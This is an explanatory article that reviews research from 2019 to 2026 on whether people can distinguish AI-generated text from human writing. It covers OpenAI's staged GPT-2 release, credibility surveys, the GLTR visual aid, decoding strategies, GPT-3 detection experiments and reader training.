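# Whether people can tell AI-written text from human writing, from OpenAI's GPT-2 report to 2026

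## What OpenAI's GPT-2 report found about human readers in 2019

Human detection of AI-generated text is readers' ability to tell, from the words alone, whether a person or a program wrote a text. Researchers measure it as detection accuracy, the share of texts whose source a reader names correctly. They compare that with the chance level, the accuracy of guessing, which is 50% when people wrote half the texts and a program wrote the rest. The question became a practical one in 2019, when OpenAI had to decide how much of its program GPT-2 to make public.

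GPT-2 is a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word and writes text by choosing one word after another. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given the opening of a news story, it continues in the same style, inventing officials and quotations. OpenAI built four versions, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The larger versions tended to write more coherently.

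### Why the release came in stages

OpenAI published the smallest GPT-2 model in February 2019 and held back the rest because it feared people would use them to fabricate news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the 355M model in May, the 774M model in August and the 1.5B model in November. Between releases, the company had time to look for misuse of the released models and share the unreleased ones with outside researchers.

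Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) named the ability of humans and machines to detect a model's output as a key variable in its social impact. Their report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, was issued by OpenAI with the August release and expanded for the November one. Detection mattered to the release decision because a propagandist gains little from producing machine-written news in bulk if readers can spot it. If they can't, each larger model is more useful to him.

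OpenAI considered evidence about readers when deciding whether to release its models. In August it cited a survey in which 72% of one group found a GPT-2 article credible, compared with 83% for a real *New York Times* article, and said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November it wrote that new survey results made it "more inclined to release" the largest model, because readers found its text only marginally more credible than the 774M model's. These positions are compatible because anyone could already download the 774M model by November, so the remaining question was how much the largest model would add.

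Solaiman and colleagues wrote that text from GPT-2 and similar models can deceive people, and that human detection will likely become more difficult. Researchers have been testing that prediction ever since. The team was more hopeful about helping readers. They wrote that visual tools can improve people's judgement, and they thought teaching people what language models get wrong could too. They expected that each time statistical detectors improved, people would change how they generated text to evade them.

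Their last claim was that if a model reproduced the full distribution of human writing, even a skilled reader who had only the text could do no better than chance, because any passage would be as likely to come from the model as from a person. This argument is about an ideal model and does not show how close a real one gets. The forecast for real models had to rest on experiments. In 2019, the main experiments on how readers responded to GPT-2's text came from two researchers with early access to the model.

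### The Cornell surveys

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, and Miles McCain, founder of the transparency group Politiwatch, ran their surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do short online tasks for small payments. They described the first round in a *Foreign Affairs* article, which Majalla reprinted as *Not Your Father's Bots*. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) later published all the surveys in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, with the stories and questionnaires in an *Appendix* (2020).

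The first round, in the summer of 2019, used the 355M model and about 500 respondents. Everyone read the first two paragraphs of a real *Times* article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. One group read the rest of the real article, and each of the other three groups read a different continuation by GPT-2. Kreps and McCain had generated 20 continuations and kept the three that seemed most convincing, reasoning that a disinformation campaign would also discard nonsensical output. Respondents then rated the story as very, somewhat, not very or not at all credible.

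Between 58% and 72% of readers found the GPT-2 story credible, depending on the continuation, compared with 83% for the real article. Solaiman and colleagues put the figure for the model at about 66%. Each group had roughly 125 people, so each group's percentage has a margin of error of seven to nine points, and the ranking of the individual stories is not very reliable. Every story also opened with genuine paragraphs from the *Times*, which helped the GPT-2 versions seem credible.

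Kreps and McCain repeated the exercise with the two larger models, sometimes giving them only one sentence of the real article to work from. Hand-picked stories from both models scored around 75%, which Solaiman and colleagues describe as statistically similar to the real article's score.

Kreps and McCain hand-picked stories for clean grammar, correct facts and a consistent subject, but they did not apply these criteria strictly. They discarded some glaring failures, including one that wandered from "Kimi Jong Un" into a long passage about Easter cake. But the stories respondents read still contained two factual errors that the *Appendix* gives as examples of what the filter was meant to remove: a congressman who chairs a non-existent Congressional Foreign Trade Committee, and a statement that DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, is the initials of Kim Jong Un's father.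 In every group, a majority of respondents still called the text credible.

In October 2019 Kreps and McCain tested stories that no one had hand-picked. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three models, all from the first sentence of the same article, and a short script deleted advertisements, newsletter prompts and unfinished endings. About 200 respondents per model each read a different story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain summed the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

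If a reader finds a story somewhat believable (3), not very accurate (2) and very clear (4), the ratings add up to 9. Totals can range from 3 to 12, and subtracting 2 rescales them to a range of 1 to 10, so the story scores 7. That is close to the mean of 6.91 for the largest model, which has 1.5B parameters. The means for the 355M and 774M models were 6.07 and 6.72. A mean of 6.91 corresponds to an average rating of just under 3 ("somewhat") per question.

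The increase in score from the 355M model to the 774M model was statistically significant, but the increase from 774M to 1.5B was not. The second increase was 0.19 points, about what would result if one reader in five had raised one of the three ratings by one point. Solaiman and colleagues suggested that the largest model's advantage lay mainly in its best stories. Of 200 readers, 19 gave its stories a perfect score, compared with 14 for the 774M model. A difference of five readers is weak evidence, and a test in the *Appendix* comparing the two full sets of scores finds no detectable difference.

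These results also led Solaiman and colleagues to correct their report. In the August version, they pointed out that one story from the 774M model had scored higher than the real article and higher than anything from the 1.5B model. In November they kept the observation but added in a footnote that such reversals happen and that the follow-up had found the 1.5B model superior overall. "Superior" overstates a difference that the survey could not separate from noise. In the October data, credibility rose clearly with model size at first, but the rise then became hard to see. These data can't be used to compare the models with human writing, because nobody in that round read a real article.

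### Why credible is not the same as undetected

Kreps and McCain also asked respondents what they were thinking when they judged a story's credibility. Many said they could not follow the story's logic. One reader of a 355M story objected that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, and a reader of a 774M story noticed that it left the United States off the UN Security Council. Others gave reasons to believe the story. One wrote, "All bets are off with Trump as president." Another recalled hearing about the missiles but was unsure of the ambassador's name. Solaiman and colleagues report many cases in which respondents explained away inaccuracies, noting an error or a missing source but then citing the story's plausibility as the reason for their score. Accuracy ratings varied more between model sizes than believability or clarity ratings did, but believability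 counted for more in readers' judgements, which helps to explain why the overall scores were so close.

A number of respondents suspected "fake news". None indicated that the story might lack a human author.

Kreps and McCain measured credibility, meaning how believable, accurate and clear readers found a text, and never asked who or what had written it. A reader may believe a report of a baseball game while knowing that software wrote it. Similarly, 17% of the people who read the genuine *Times* article did not find it credible, but that does not mean they thought a machine had written it. So the share of readers who found a GPT-2 story credible, 72%, does not imply a detection accuracy of 28% or any other figure.

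The respondents' failure to mention machine authors shows that the possibility did not occur to them unprompted, in a year when few people had reason to think of it. Someone scrolling past a news story is in much the same position. The result does not show how well the respondents would have done if they had been told that a program had written half the stories.

In the abstract of their published paper, Kreps and colleagues conclude that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing between AI- and human-generated text", but the finding still came from asking whether a story was credible. Similar credibility ratings for two texts are weak evidence that readers could not tell them apart if asked to. Kreps and McCain are more careful in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, where they say that readers can identify dubious features such as grammatical or factual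 errors and still conclude that a story is authentic.

The paper also reports an experiment on politics, in which 1,506 respondents read a story about a caravan of Central American migrants. The story came from the Huffington Post, the Associated Press or Fox News. Some respondents read the original, some read a continuation by the 1.5B model, and some read the same continuation with a warning that the article might contain false statements and AI-generated content. Partisanship affected how credible people found the story, but reading it did little to change their views on policy. Republicans still supported a border wall and Democrats still opposed it, whatever they had read and whether or not they believed it. College graduates and people who read news online every day were less credulous than the rest. The small effect on opinion is the more reassuring result for someone worried about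 disinformation, and it does not depend on readers recognising AI-written text. The study was not fully independent of OpenAI, since Brundage worked there and the company supplied early access to GPT-2, as the authors disclose.

### GLTR and the case for helping readers

Solaiman and colleagues relied on other studies for direct evidence on detection. They cited *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019), in which crowdworkers did no better than chance, and *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019), which studied a visual aid for readers. The aid uses the fact that most systems keep their text fluent by choosing words they rank as likely to come next, while human writers use less likely words more often. In the *GLTR* samples, human-written texts used words outside the model's 100 most likely choices 2.41 times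 as often as generated texts did.

The tool shows that habit by running a language model over a passage and checking how high each word ranks among the model's predictions for that position. It colors words in the top 10 green, those in the rest of the top 100 yellow, those in the rest of the top 1,000 red, and lower-ranked words purple. Machine text comes out mostly green and yellow, while a newspaper article or a scientific abstract has red and purple scattered through it.

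Gehrmann and colleagues tested it on 35 students in a university course on language processing. Each student judged five texts without the colours, had a brief tutorial, and then judged five more with them, with 90 seconds to decide. Each set contained two *Times* excerpts, two GPT-2 texts and one article by Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s automated system for local sports and election reports. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%.

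The students' starting score was lower than the 60% they would have got by calling every text fake, since only 40% of the texts were real. Without the colours, they judged 56% of the texts to be real. Like the respondents in the Cornell surveys, they tended to mistake fakes for real texts, even though they knew that some were fake. The gain of 18 points is large, but the coloured round always came second, so some of the improvement may have come from the tutorial or from practice. Solaiman and colleagues also noted that, with this method, it is much easier to flag a text as very likely synthetic than to be confident that it is not.

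Ippolito and colleagues thought the colour-coding was unlikely to stay effective once models could produce good text without statistical anomalies. Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledged that their tool depends on programs favouring likely words. They wrote that a forger could force a model to use rarer words, but the text would then lose coherence, which might make it harder to fool human readers.

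Solaiman and colleagues proposed relying on metadata once the text itself is no longer enough to tell whether a machine wrote it. This metadata includes how long the text took to write, how many accounts share an internet address, and who is connected to whom on a platform. Platforms already used such signals against spam and propaganda written by people, which somewhat reassured the researchers, though they did not consider metadata a complete solution.

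## How the way a model picks its words changes who can detect it

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a separate rule, called the decoding strategy, uses them to choose one. The same model can therefore write quite differently under different strategies. In a 2019 experiment, Ippolito and colleagues tested whether the decoding strategy affects how easily people and software detect the text. They found that the strategy that best fooled people produced the text that software detected most easily.

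### Three ways to pick a word

Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "The captain steered the ship into the" and can choose from only six words.

| Next word | Model's probability (untruncated) | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | 0.40 | 0.615 | 0.50 |
| port | 0.25 | 0.385 | 0.31 |
| bay | 0.15 | – | 0.19 |
| storm | 0.10 | – | – |
| fog | 0.06 | – | – |
| oven | 0.04 | – | – |

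Untruncated random sampling picks each word with the probability the model assigns it, so "harbour" comes up 40% of the time and "oven" 4%.

Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely words. With k = 2, "harbour" and "port" remain. Their probabilities add up to 0.65, so the program divides each by 0.65 to make the total 1 again, which gives 0.615 and 0.385.

Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the most likely words, in order, until their combined probability reaches a threshold p. With p = 0.80, the running total goes 0.40, 0.65, 0.80, so it keeps three words, and dividing their probabilities by 0.80 gives 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19. The number of words kept changes from step to step. If the model gave one word a probability of 0.95, nucleus sampling would keep only that word, while top-k would still keep the second most likely word.

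Real models choose among tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and GPT-2 has about 50,000 of them. Most are very unlikely at any given step, but their combined probability is large enough that untruncated sampling regularly picks one. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of an odd word is 2% at each step. About 98% of 192-token texts would then contain at least one (1 − 0.98^192), compared with only 28% of 16-token texts. A single odd word, such as "oven", may be enough for a reader to tell that a machine wrote the text.

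Truncation lowers that risk, but it can also exclude good words. In the example, nucleus sampling rules out "oven", and it also rules out "storm" and "fog", which a novelist might well have wanted.

### Crowdworkers and briefed students

Ippolito and colleagues generated text with the 774M version of GPT-2, using top-k sampling (k = 40), nucleus sampling (p = 0.96) and untruncated sampling. They showed readers 50 excerpts from each method and 150 excerpts of human-written web text similar to GPT-2's training data. A reader first saw 16 tokens, roughly a dozen words, and rated the excerpt as definitely human, possibly human, possibly machine or definitely machine. The excerpt then doubled in length until it reached 128 tokens, and finally grew to 192. The reader could revise the rating at each step.

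Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk made 900 judgements, and their accuracy stayed near 50% even on the longest excerpts. When they answered "definitely", they chose "human" more than 70% of the time, although a machine had written half the texts.

The researchers then gave the same task to 22 university students, who had first discussed ten hand-picked examples as a group, six of them machine-written. They identified 71.4% of the full excerpts correctly. Ippolito and colleagues call the students "expert raters", which is misleading because the group discussion was their only guidance.

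The briefing may not explain the whole gain of about 21 points, because the two groups differed in other ways. On questions that told readers which answer to select, the students got 91.8% right and the crowdworkers 83%, so inattention probably explains part of the crowdworkers' poor result.

Individual students varied widely. The best scored 85% or more, but everyone clearly above 85% had judged 14 excerpts or fewer. The best score among students who judged more was 84.6%, on 40 excerpts. Pairs of students agreed on only 59% of excerpts. Two readers who were each right 71% of the time and made mistakes independently would agree about that often, with both right on 51% of excerpts and both wrong on 8%. If the students' errors were independent, a majority vote of three would have been right about 80% of the time.

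### Where people and software part ways

Ippolito and colleagues tested software detection with BERT, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. They trained a separate copy for each decoding strategy, on roughly 200,000 machine-written and 200,000 human-written excerpts. The table gives detection accuracy on 192-token excerpts.

| Decoding strategy | Briefed students | BERT detector |
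|---|---|---|
| Top-k (k = 40) | 64% | 88% |
| Nucleus (p = 0.96) | 77% | 81% |
| Untruncated | 71% | 79% |

The detector beat the students on all three kinds of text, by 24 points on top-k text but only four on nucleus text. Top-k text was the easiest of the three for the detector to identify, although the students found it the hardest.

Two of the excerpts show why. One, about Alabama and Atlanta, called Atlanta the "information hub of the nation's capital". At least two students recognised it as machine-written, but the detector classified it as human. The other, generated with top-k, was a fluent, rather dull passage about the growing demand for art education. At least two students thought a person had written it, while the detector correctly classified it as machine-written.

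People notice errors of meaning, such as a false statement or a change of subject halfway through. Top-k produces fewer of these because it never picks an unlikely word. But this also makes it use common words too often, which people are poor at noticing and software detects easily. A much simpler program that only counted how often each token appeared, ignoring order, was 79% accurate on top-k text but about 60% accurate on the other two kinds. Solaiman and colleagues report the same pattern for OpenAI's own simple detector, which was 93% accurate on top-k text from the largest GPT-2 model and 74% accurate on untruncated text.

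Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how often truncation rules out the words people use. They ran human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles through five open models and checked whether truncation would have kept each token the writer had used. It would have excluded about 18% of the tokens at k = 10 and about 8% at k = 50. In a separate test with GPT-2 models at k = 10, it excluded 42% of the tokens in content words (nouns, verbs and the like), such as "storm" and "fog" in the example, and 12% of those in function words such as "the" and "of".

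The detector's high scores depend on testing each copy of BERT on text from the same model and decoding strategy that it had trained on. When Ippolito and colleagues tested the top-k detector on untruncated text, its accuracy fell to 44%, worse than guessing, but the copy trained on nucleus text scored between 78% and 81% on all three kinds of text. The students had no training tailored to one strategy, and nobody told them which strategy had produced an excerpt.

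### How solid the human result is

In the table, people were better at spotting nucleus text than untruncated text, by 77% to 71%. If unlikely words make a text easier to spot, untruncated text should have been the easiest. Ippolito and colleagues nevertheless write that the two kinds of text were "equivalently difficult" for readers, and they don't explain the gap.

The most likely explanation is the small sample. The students made between 74 and 87 judgements of machine-written text per strategy, which the researchers matched with judgements of human text. Each percentage therefore has a margin of error of seven or eight points. The six-point gap between nucleus and untruncated text and the seven-point gap between untruncated and top-k text could easily be noise. Only the 13-point gap between top-k and nucleus text is hard to attribute to chance.

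*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger experiment that provided better evidence. Students on an artificial intelligence course at the University of Pennsylvania played a game in which they read a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time. The passage began with human writing and usually switched to a model's continuation, and the player had to say where. Players earned five points for choosing the right sentence, one point less for each sentence they were late, and nothing for guessing too early. Random guessing would have averaged 1.31 points. The researchers had 21,646 judgements after filtering out players who gamed the scoring.

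Most of the text came from GPT-2, and the researchers compared three nucleus sampling settings for the 1.5B model. At p = 0 the model always picks the most likely word, and at p = 1 it samples from its whole vocabulary according to each word's probability.

| Genre | p = 0 | p = 0.4 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 1.48 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
| News | 1.68 | 1.79 | 2.20 |

Players did better on untruncated text in both genres, by margins well outside the statistical error, while the difference between p = 0 and p = 0.4 was negligible. This is much firmer support for the human half of the trade-off than the original 22 students could provide. It also fits Ippolito and colleagues' suggestion that p would have to be well below the usual 0.92 to 0.98 for people to find the text much more human than untruncated output. A smaller round with GPT-3, OpenAI's far larger successor to GPT-2, showed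 the same pattern for news but not clearly for stories.

The reasons players gave also fit the explanation. Players who cited a lapse in common sense, an irrelevant sentence or a contradiction averaged just over 2.5 points, compared with 1.78 for those who cited bad grammar.

Stricter truncation does not always make text more convincing, though. For *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), Dou, Forbes and colleagues paid trained crowdworkers to mark errors in paragraphs that GPT-3 wrote under 14 decoding settings. The model went off topic more often when it chose from a wider range of words, and repeated itself when the range was narrower. Always taking the most likely word produced the most errors of any GPT-3 setting, but the fewest once the researchers added a penalty for reusing words. Dugan and colleagues used a similar penalty throughout, which probably explains why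 repetition did not give away their p = 0 text.

### What longer excerpts add

Longer texts were easier for everyone. At 16 tokens the students' most common answer by far was "possibly human", and most of their mistakes were taking machine text for human. They became more confident as the excerpts grew, and by 192 tokens their votes had split about evenly. They also needed more text to decide on "machine" than on "human". That makes sense if readers assume a human author until they notice an error, since the first error may come late in the text.

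Software also needs length, but for a statistical reason, since a short excerpt is too small a sample to show how often a writer uses common words. On nucleus and untruncated text that GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, BERT's accuracy rose from about 55% on the shortest excerpts to about 81% on the longest. OpenAI's stronger detector passed roughly 90% accuracy at 100 tokens, or about 70 English words.

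Top-k text was again the exception, with BERT needing only 16 tokens to exceed 80% accuracy. Without a prompt, top-k must start every text with one of the same 40 tokens, so a detector could identify the source from the first two tokens about 90% of the time. Giving the model a single human-written word to start from cut the detector's accuracy to about 65%.

This sensitivity to one word is a reason to be cautious about the whole experiment. Ippolito and colleagues used a one-word prompt for the excerpts in the human test because they wanted to test how human the text seemed, not how well it followed an opening. People who use a language model to write a news story or a review give it far more information. The study also covered only one family of models and only English web text. Some of that text had broken formatting because the researchers' source had stripped out the web code, and this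 was often why students mistook human writing for a machine's.

### Newer models and chat models

The software half of the trade-off has held up on a more recent model. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) tested detectors on text from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, under 37 decoding settings. A detector's score was the chance that it rated a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 means guessing. One leading detector scored 0.99 on top-k text with k = 10 and 0.64 with k = 1,000. Under some settings that spread the choice of words still wider, the score fell close to zero, meaning the detector consistently ranked machine text as the more human. Much of that text was nonsense that a person would have rejected at a glance, but the study did not test human readers.

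Most people now meet AI-written text through chat models, which developers train further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. After this training, the decoding method makes much less difference. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures a model's effective number of plausible next words, in which evenly matched candidates count in full and unlikely ones count very little. The ship example scores about 4.6 on this measure. In Llama models, the extra training reduced the number by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. With so few candidates left, top-k and nucleus sampling have almost nothing to remove. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (2024) also reports, for several model families, that performance depends less on the decoding method after such training.

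The training also changes style directly. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) tested 16 models, mostly chat models, on continuing human-written passages in the same style. Most of the models wrote denser, more informational prose than the human author.

None of these studies asked readers to tell chat-model text from human writing, so it is unknown whether people and software still differ in which text they can detect. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that simple classifiers detect two chat models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, almost perfectly. But they could use only the companies' default decoding settings, so they could not tell whether training or decoding was responsible. A model with only one or two plausible words at each step will seldom write an unlikely one such as "oven", so readers have to look for other signs, such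 as the style the model acquired in training.

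## GPT-3 and the fall of untrained readers to chance, 2020 to 2024

In 2020 OpenAI finished GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2. The company also trained seven smaller versions, which let its researchers check the 2019 forecast that machine text would become harder for people to detect. Unlike the Cornell surveys, their experiment asked readers whether a person or a machine had written each article.

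### News articles from eight models

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, took 25 headlines and subheadings from the news site Newser and had each model write articles of about 200 words for them. They first gave each model three earlier news articles as examples. A program selected the outputs so that nobody could hand-pick the convincing ones. About 80 Americans per model took a quiz of 25 articles, roughly half of them real. They could rate each article as "more likely" or "very likely" written by a human or by a machine, or answer "I don't know". The accuracy figures exclude the "I don't know" answers.

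A score near 50% could mean that people were clicking at random. To check, Brown and colleagues gave another group deliberately bad articles from a small model that had seen no samples and chose its words more randomly.

| Source of the machine articles | Detection accuracy | "I don't know" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model | 86% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3 Small (125 million parameters) | 76% | 4.9% |
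| GPT-3 Medium | 61% | 6.0% |
| GPT-3 Large | 68% | 8.7% |
| GPT-3 XL | 62% | 7.5% |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 62% | 7.1% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 60% | 6.2% |
| GPT-3 13B | 55% | 7.1% |
| GPT-3 175B | 52% | 7.8% |

Readers' accuracy clearly fell as the models got larger, although they did better on the Large model than on Medium. For the 175B model, the margin of error spans 49% to 54%, which is consistent with guessing. Readers spent more time on the larger models' articles, so they probably had not stopped trying.

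Accuracy varied widely between articles. Only 12% of answers were right for the most convincing GPT-3 article, about a split in the United Methodist Church. It said the Evangelical United Brethren left the church in 1968, when they actually merged with the Methodist Church that year. Few readers would know this, and they were told not to look anything up. Readers did best, at 61%, on an article in which a talk-show guest repeated "You can change your mind" several times in a row.

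In the GPT-2 experiment by Ippolito and colleagues, longer excerpts had been easier to judge. Brown and colleagues therefore ran a second test with GPT-3 articles of about 500 words, based on Reuters world news. Accuracy was again 52%, compared with 88% for deliberately bad articles.

Readers still have difficulty telling AI-written news from human-written news, and this is now true even for models smaller than GPT-3. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) tested 1,054 people on articles from six models, some with as few as 7 billion parameters, and found that participants could not reliably detect articles from any of the six.

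### Stories, news and recipes

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, compared GPT-3 with the largest GPT-2 model on stories, news articles and recipes. The stories all began "Once upon a time", and the human ones came from Reddit. The human news articles were local reporting from 15 American newspapers, and the models received a headline and first sentence to continue. For recipes, the models received a title and a list of ingredients. For each kind of text, the researchers collected 50 human examples and 50 from each model, and cut each one off at the end of a sentence soon after 100 words.

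They recruited 780 crowdworkers, 130 for each combination of model and kind of text. Each person rated five texts on the four-point scale that Ippolito and colleagues used, and explained every answer.

| Kind of text | Accuracy, GPT-2 | Accuracy, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 48% |
| News | 57% | 51% |
| Recipes | 55% | 50% |
| All | 57.9% | 49.9% |

Readers were no less sure of themselves with GPT-3. They chose one of the "definitely" answers about half the time with either model.

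### Separating skill from bias

Crowdworkers in the GPT-3 groups answered "human" about two-thirds of the time, although the model had written half the texts. This tendency to prefer one answer whatever the text is called response bias. The figures for news show that it did not cause the poor scores.

Readers caught 37% of the GPT-3 news articles. When half the texts are human, overall accuracy is the average of the percentages of machine and human texts identified correctly, so an accuracy of 51% means that readers recognised 65% of the human articles ((37 + 65) / 2 = 51). They wrongly flagged the other 35% as machine-written. Other figures in the paper imply a false positive rate nearer 32%, so "about a third" is a safe estimate.

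Readers flagged 37% of the machine articles as AI-written, along with about 35% of the human ones. They guessed "human" more often than not and could barely tell the two apart.

Readers' tendency to call texts human did not in itself lower their accuracy. On a balanced set, someone who calls every text human scores 50%, and so, on average, does someone who flags a random third as machine-written. Accuracy differs from 50% by half the gap between the share of machine texts caught and the share of human texts wrongly flagged. With GPT-2 news, readers caught 47% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged 33% of the human ones, a gap of 14 points, so their accuracy was 57%. With GPT-3, they wrongly flagged human writing about as often as before but caught fewer of the machine articles.

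False positives matter more outside experiments, where human and machine-written articles rarely appear in equal numbers. If machines had written one article in ten, the same readers would flag about 35 of every 100 articles as machine-written and be right about four of them.

### What readers looked at

Clark and colleagues sorted 150 of the explanations from the GPT-3 groups by topic. Of the labels they assigned, 47% concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and 25% concerned content, meaning what the text said and whether it made sense. The remaining 28% concerned what machines can or cannot do. Form was a poor guide because GPT-3 rarely made grammatical mistakes and could imitate most styles.

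The explanations also contradicted one another. Readers cited spelling errors, formality and clarity as signs of both human and machine writing. One expected AI to have "terrible grammer", while another took a missing Oxford comma as proof of a human because "A computer would know better." Many assumed that a machine could not write about feelings. One reader judged a GPT-3 story to be human-written because its pirate would rather be at home with his wife and son than at sea, a wish the reader thought a machine wouldn't understand.

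Clark and colleagues found that readers judging GPT-3 agreed with each other about as often as chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was between 0.00 and 0.05. Since these readers were right only about half the time, a majority vote would probably not have helped them.

### Three short trainings

Clark and colleagues then recruited 1,170 new participants to see whether a few minutes of preparation would help people recognize GPT-3 text. One group read instructions to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. Another judged three practice texts and saw the right answer and an explanation after each. A third saw three pairs of texts, each pair with the same opening, and had to pick the machine-written one before seeing the answer.

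In the table, the first number in each pair is the percentage of GPT-3 texts that readers flagged as machine-written. The second is the percentage of human texts they wrongly flagged, calculated as in the news example.

| Training | Overall accuracy | Stories | News | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36 / 40 | 37 / 35 | 34 / 34 |
| Instructions | 52% | 42 / 42 | 43 / 31 | 33 / 33 |
| Examples | 55% | 53 / 39 | 45 / 39 | 51 / 39 |
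| Paired comparison | 53% | 57 / 45 | 48 / 44 | 46 / 44 |

Only the examples produced a statistically significant improvement overall. After seeing them, readers caught far more of GPT-3's stories and recipes without becoming much more suspicious of human ones. Paired comparison mostly made readers more suspicious of all texts. In news and recipes, they flagged about ten percentage points more of both the human and GPT-3 texts as AI-written, so their accuracy hardly changed. The written instructions were the easiest training to ignore, since readers didn't have to do anything in response.

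The examples also changed what people paid attention to. The share of labels about content doubled to 50%, and fewer readers based their judgments on what they thought machines couldn't do. Accuracy improved most on stories, by 8.6 points, compared with 6.2 on recipes and 1.9 on news. Clark and colleagues suggest that stories improved most because the examples may have corrected the belief that a machine cannot be creative.

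Training with examples didn't produce a significant gain for any single kind of text. The overall comparison had 390 readers in each group, but the comparison for each kind of text had only 130, and a score based on five judgements is very noisy. The best training also differed by subject, with instructions working best for news and examples for recipes. So a few worked examples probably help a little, but this experiment can't show which kinds of text they help with.

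### Ability or effort

Researchers who build language models had long asked crowdworkers how human a text sounded, as a measure of its quality. Clark and colleagues concluded that untrained readers' answers are a poor measure, because these readers judge a text by its surface features and underestimate what models can do. They recommended training evaluators with examples, or asking whether a text is useful, for instance whether its advice would help someone.

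The experiment may have measured effort as much as ability. The first task paid $1.25, which at the researchers' target of $10 an hour allowed seven or eight minutes to read five texts and write five explanations. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks reward speed, while finding GPT-3's errors takes careful reading. They rejected the work of 445 people, 18.6% of the total, for reasons such as copied or vague explanations. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites studies that needed English teachers or trained, in-person evaluators to tell AI-written text from human writing.

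Lack of effort does not fully explain the low accuracy, though. In the longer GPT-3 news test, Brown and colleagues paid participants $12, asked comprehension questions and revealed each article in stages to encourage close reading. Accuracy stayed at 52%. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) tested the role of effort more directly by offering half the participants in one experiment a $3 bonus, on top of $1.40, for getting at least nine of 12 texts right. The bonus made no difference to accuracy.

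### Whether practice helps

A pilot of RoFT, the game of spotting where a machine takes over a passage, offers some evidence on whether practice helps. Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (*RoFT*, 2020) paid 200 crowdworkers to play ten rounds each with news text. About a quarter failed an attention check. The rest found the exact sentence 15.8% of the time and improved little or not at all over the ten rounds, even though the game revealed the answer after each one. The researchers noted that they had paid for completed rounds, not for correct answers.

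Dugan and colleagues found that university students did better in the larger version of the game. They chose the exact sentence where the machine text began 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Even in an easy version, where the passage switched to an unrelated news article instead of machine text, players averaged only 2.75 points out of 5.

The students came from two sections of a course. One section received fixed course credit and basic instructions, and its scores did not improve with practice. The other earned credit in proportion to points and received a detailed guide to the errors models make, and its scores rose over time. The researchers changed the incentive and the guidance together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. In an exit survey, having read the guide was the best predictor of a player's score, which suggests the guidance mattered more, although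 keener players may have been more likely to read it.

Recipes were the easiest kind of text in the game, but they had been the hardest kind of GPT-2 text for Clark's crowdworkers to detect. A recipe begins with its ingredients, so a player who reads for meaning can notice when a step adds cream that isn't on the list. Players cited lapses of common sense in 26% of their explanations for recipes, compared with 10% for news and stories.

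Most of this evidence concerns GPT-2. In a later round with GPT-3, scores did not differ significantly from those for GPT-2. Dugan and colleagues attributed this mainly to the format, which hides the rest of the passage and requires far more data to distinguish strong models. Their results therefore don't show that practice helps readers detect GPT-3.

### Cues that mislead

Jakesch and colleagues studied why readers fail, using the short profiles people write about themselves online. They trained versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on real profiles from Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and the freelance marketplace Guru, then mixed the models' profiles with real ones. They ran six experiments with 4,600 participants, and the 4,000 in the three main experiments were right between 50% and 52% of the time. Telling participants after each answer whether they were right did not improve their accuracy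 over the 12 profiles they judged.

The readers agreed with each other only slightly, at 0.07 on a scale similar to Krippendorff's alpha, but there were enough judgements for the researchers to be confident that agreement was above zero. Since the readers agreed more than chance would predict but were right only as often as chance, they must have shared some misleading cues. Jakesch and colleagues looked for these cues by comparing the features that made readers suspect AI with the features that were actually more common in AI profiles.

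| Feature of the profile | Change in odds that readers suspected AI | Change in odds that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +10% | +23% |
| Repetition | +8% | +47% |
| Grammatical problems | +5% | −15% |
| Unusual word pairs | +4% | −33% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |

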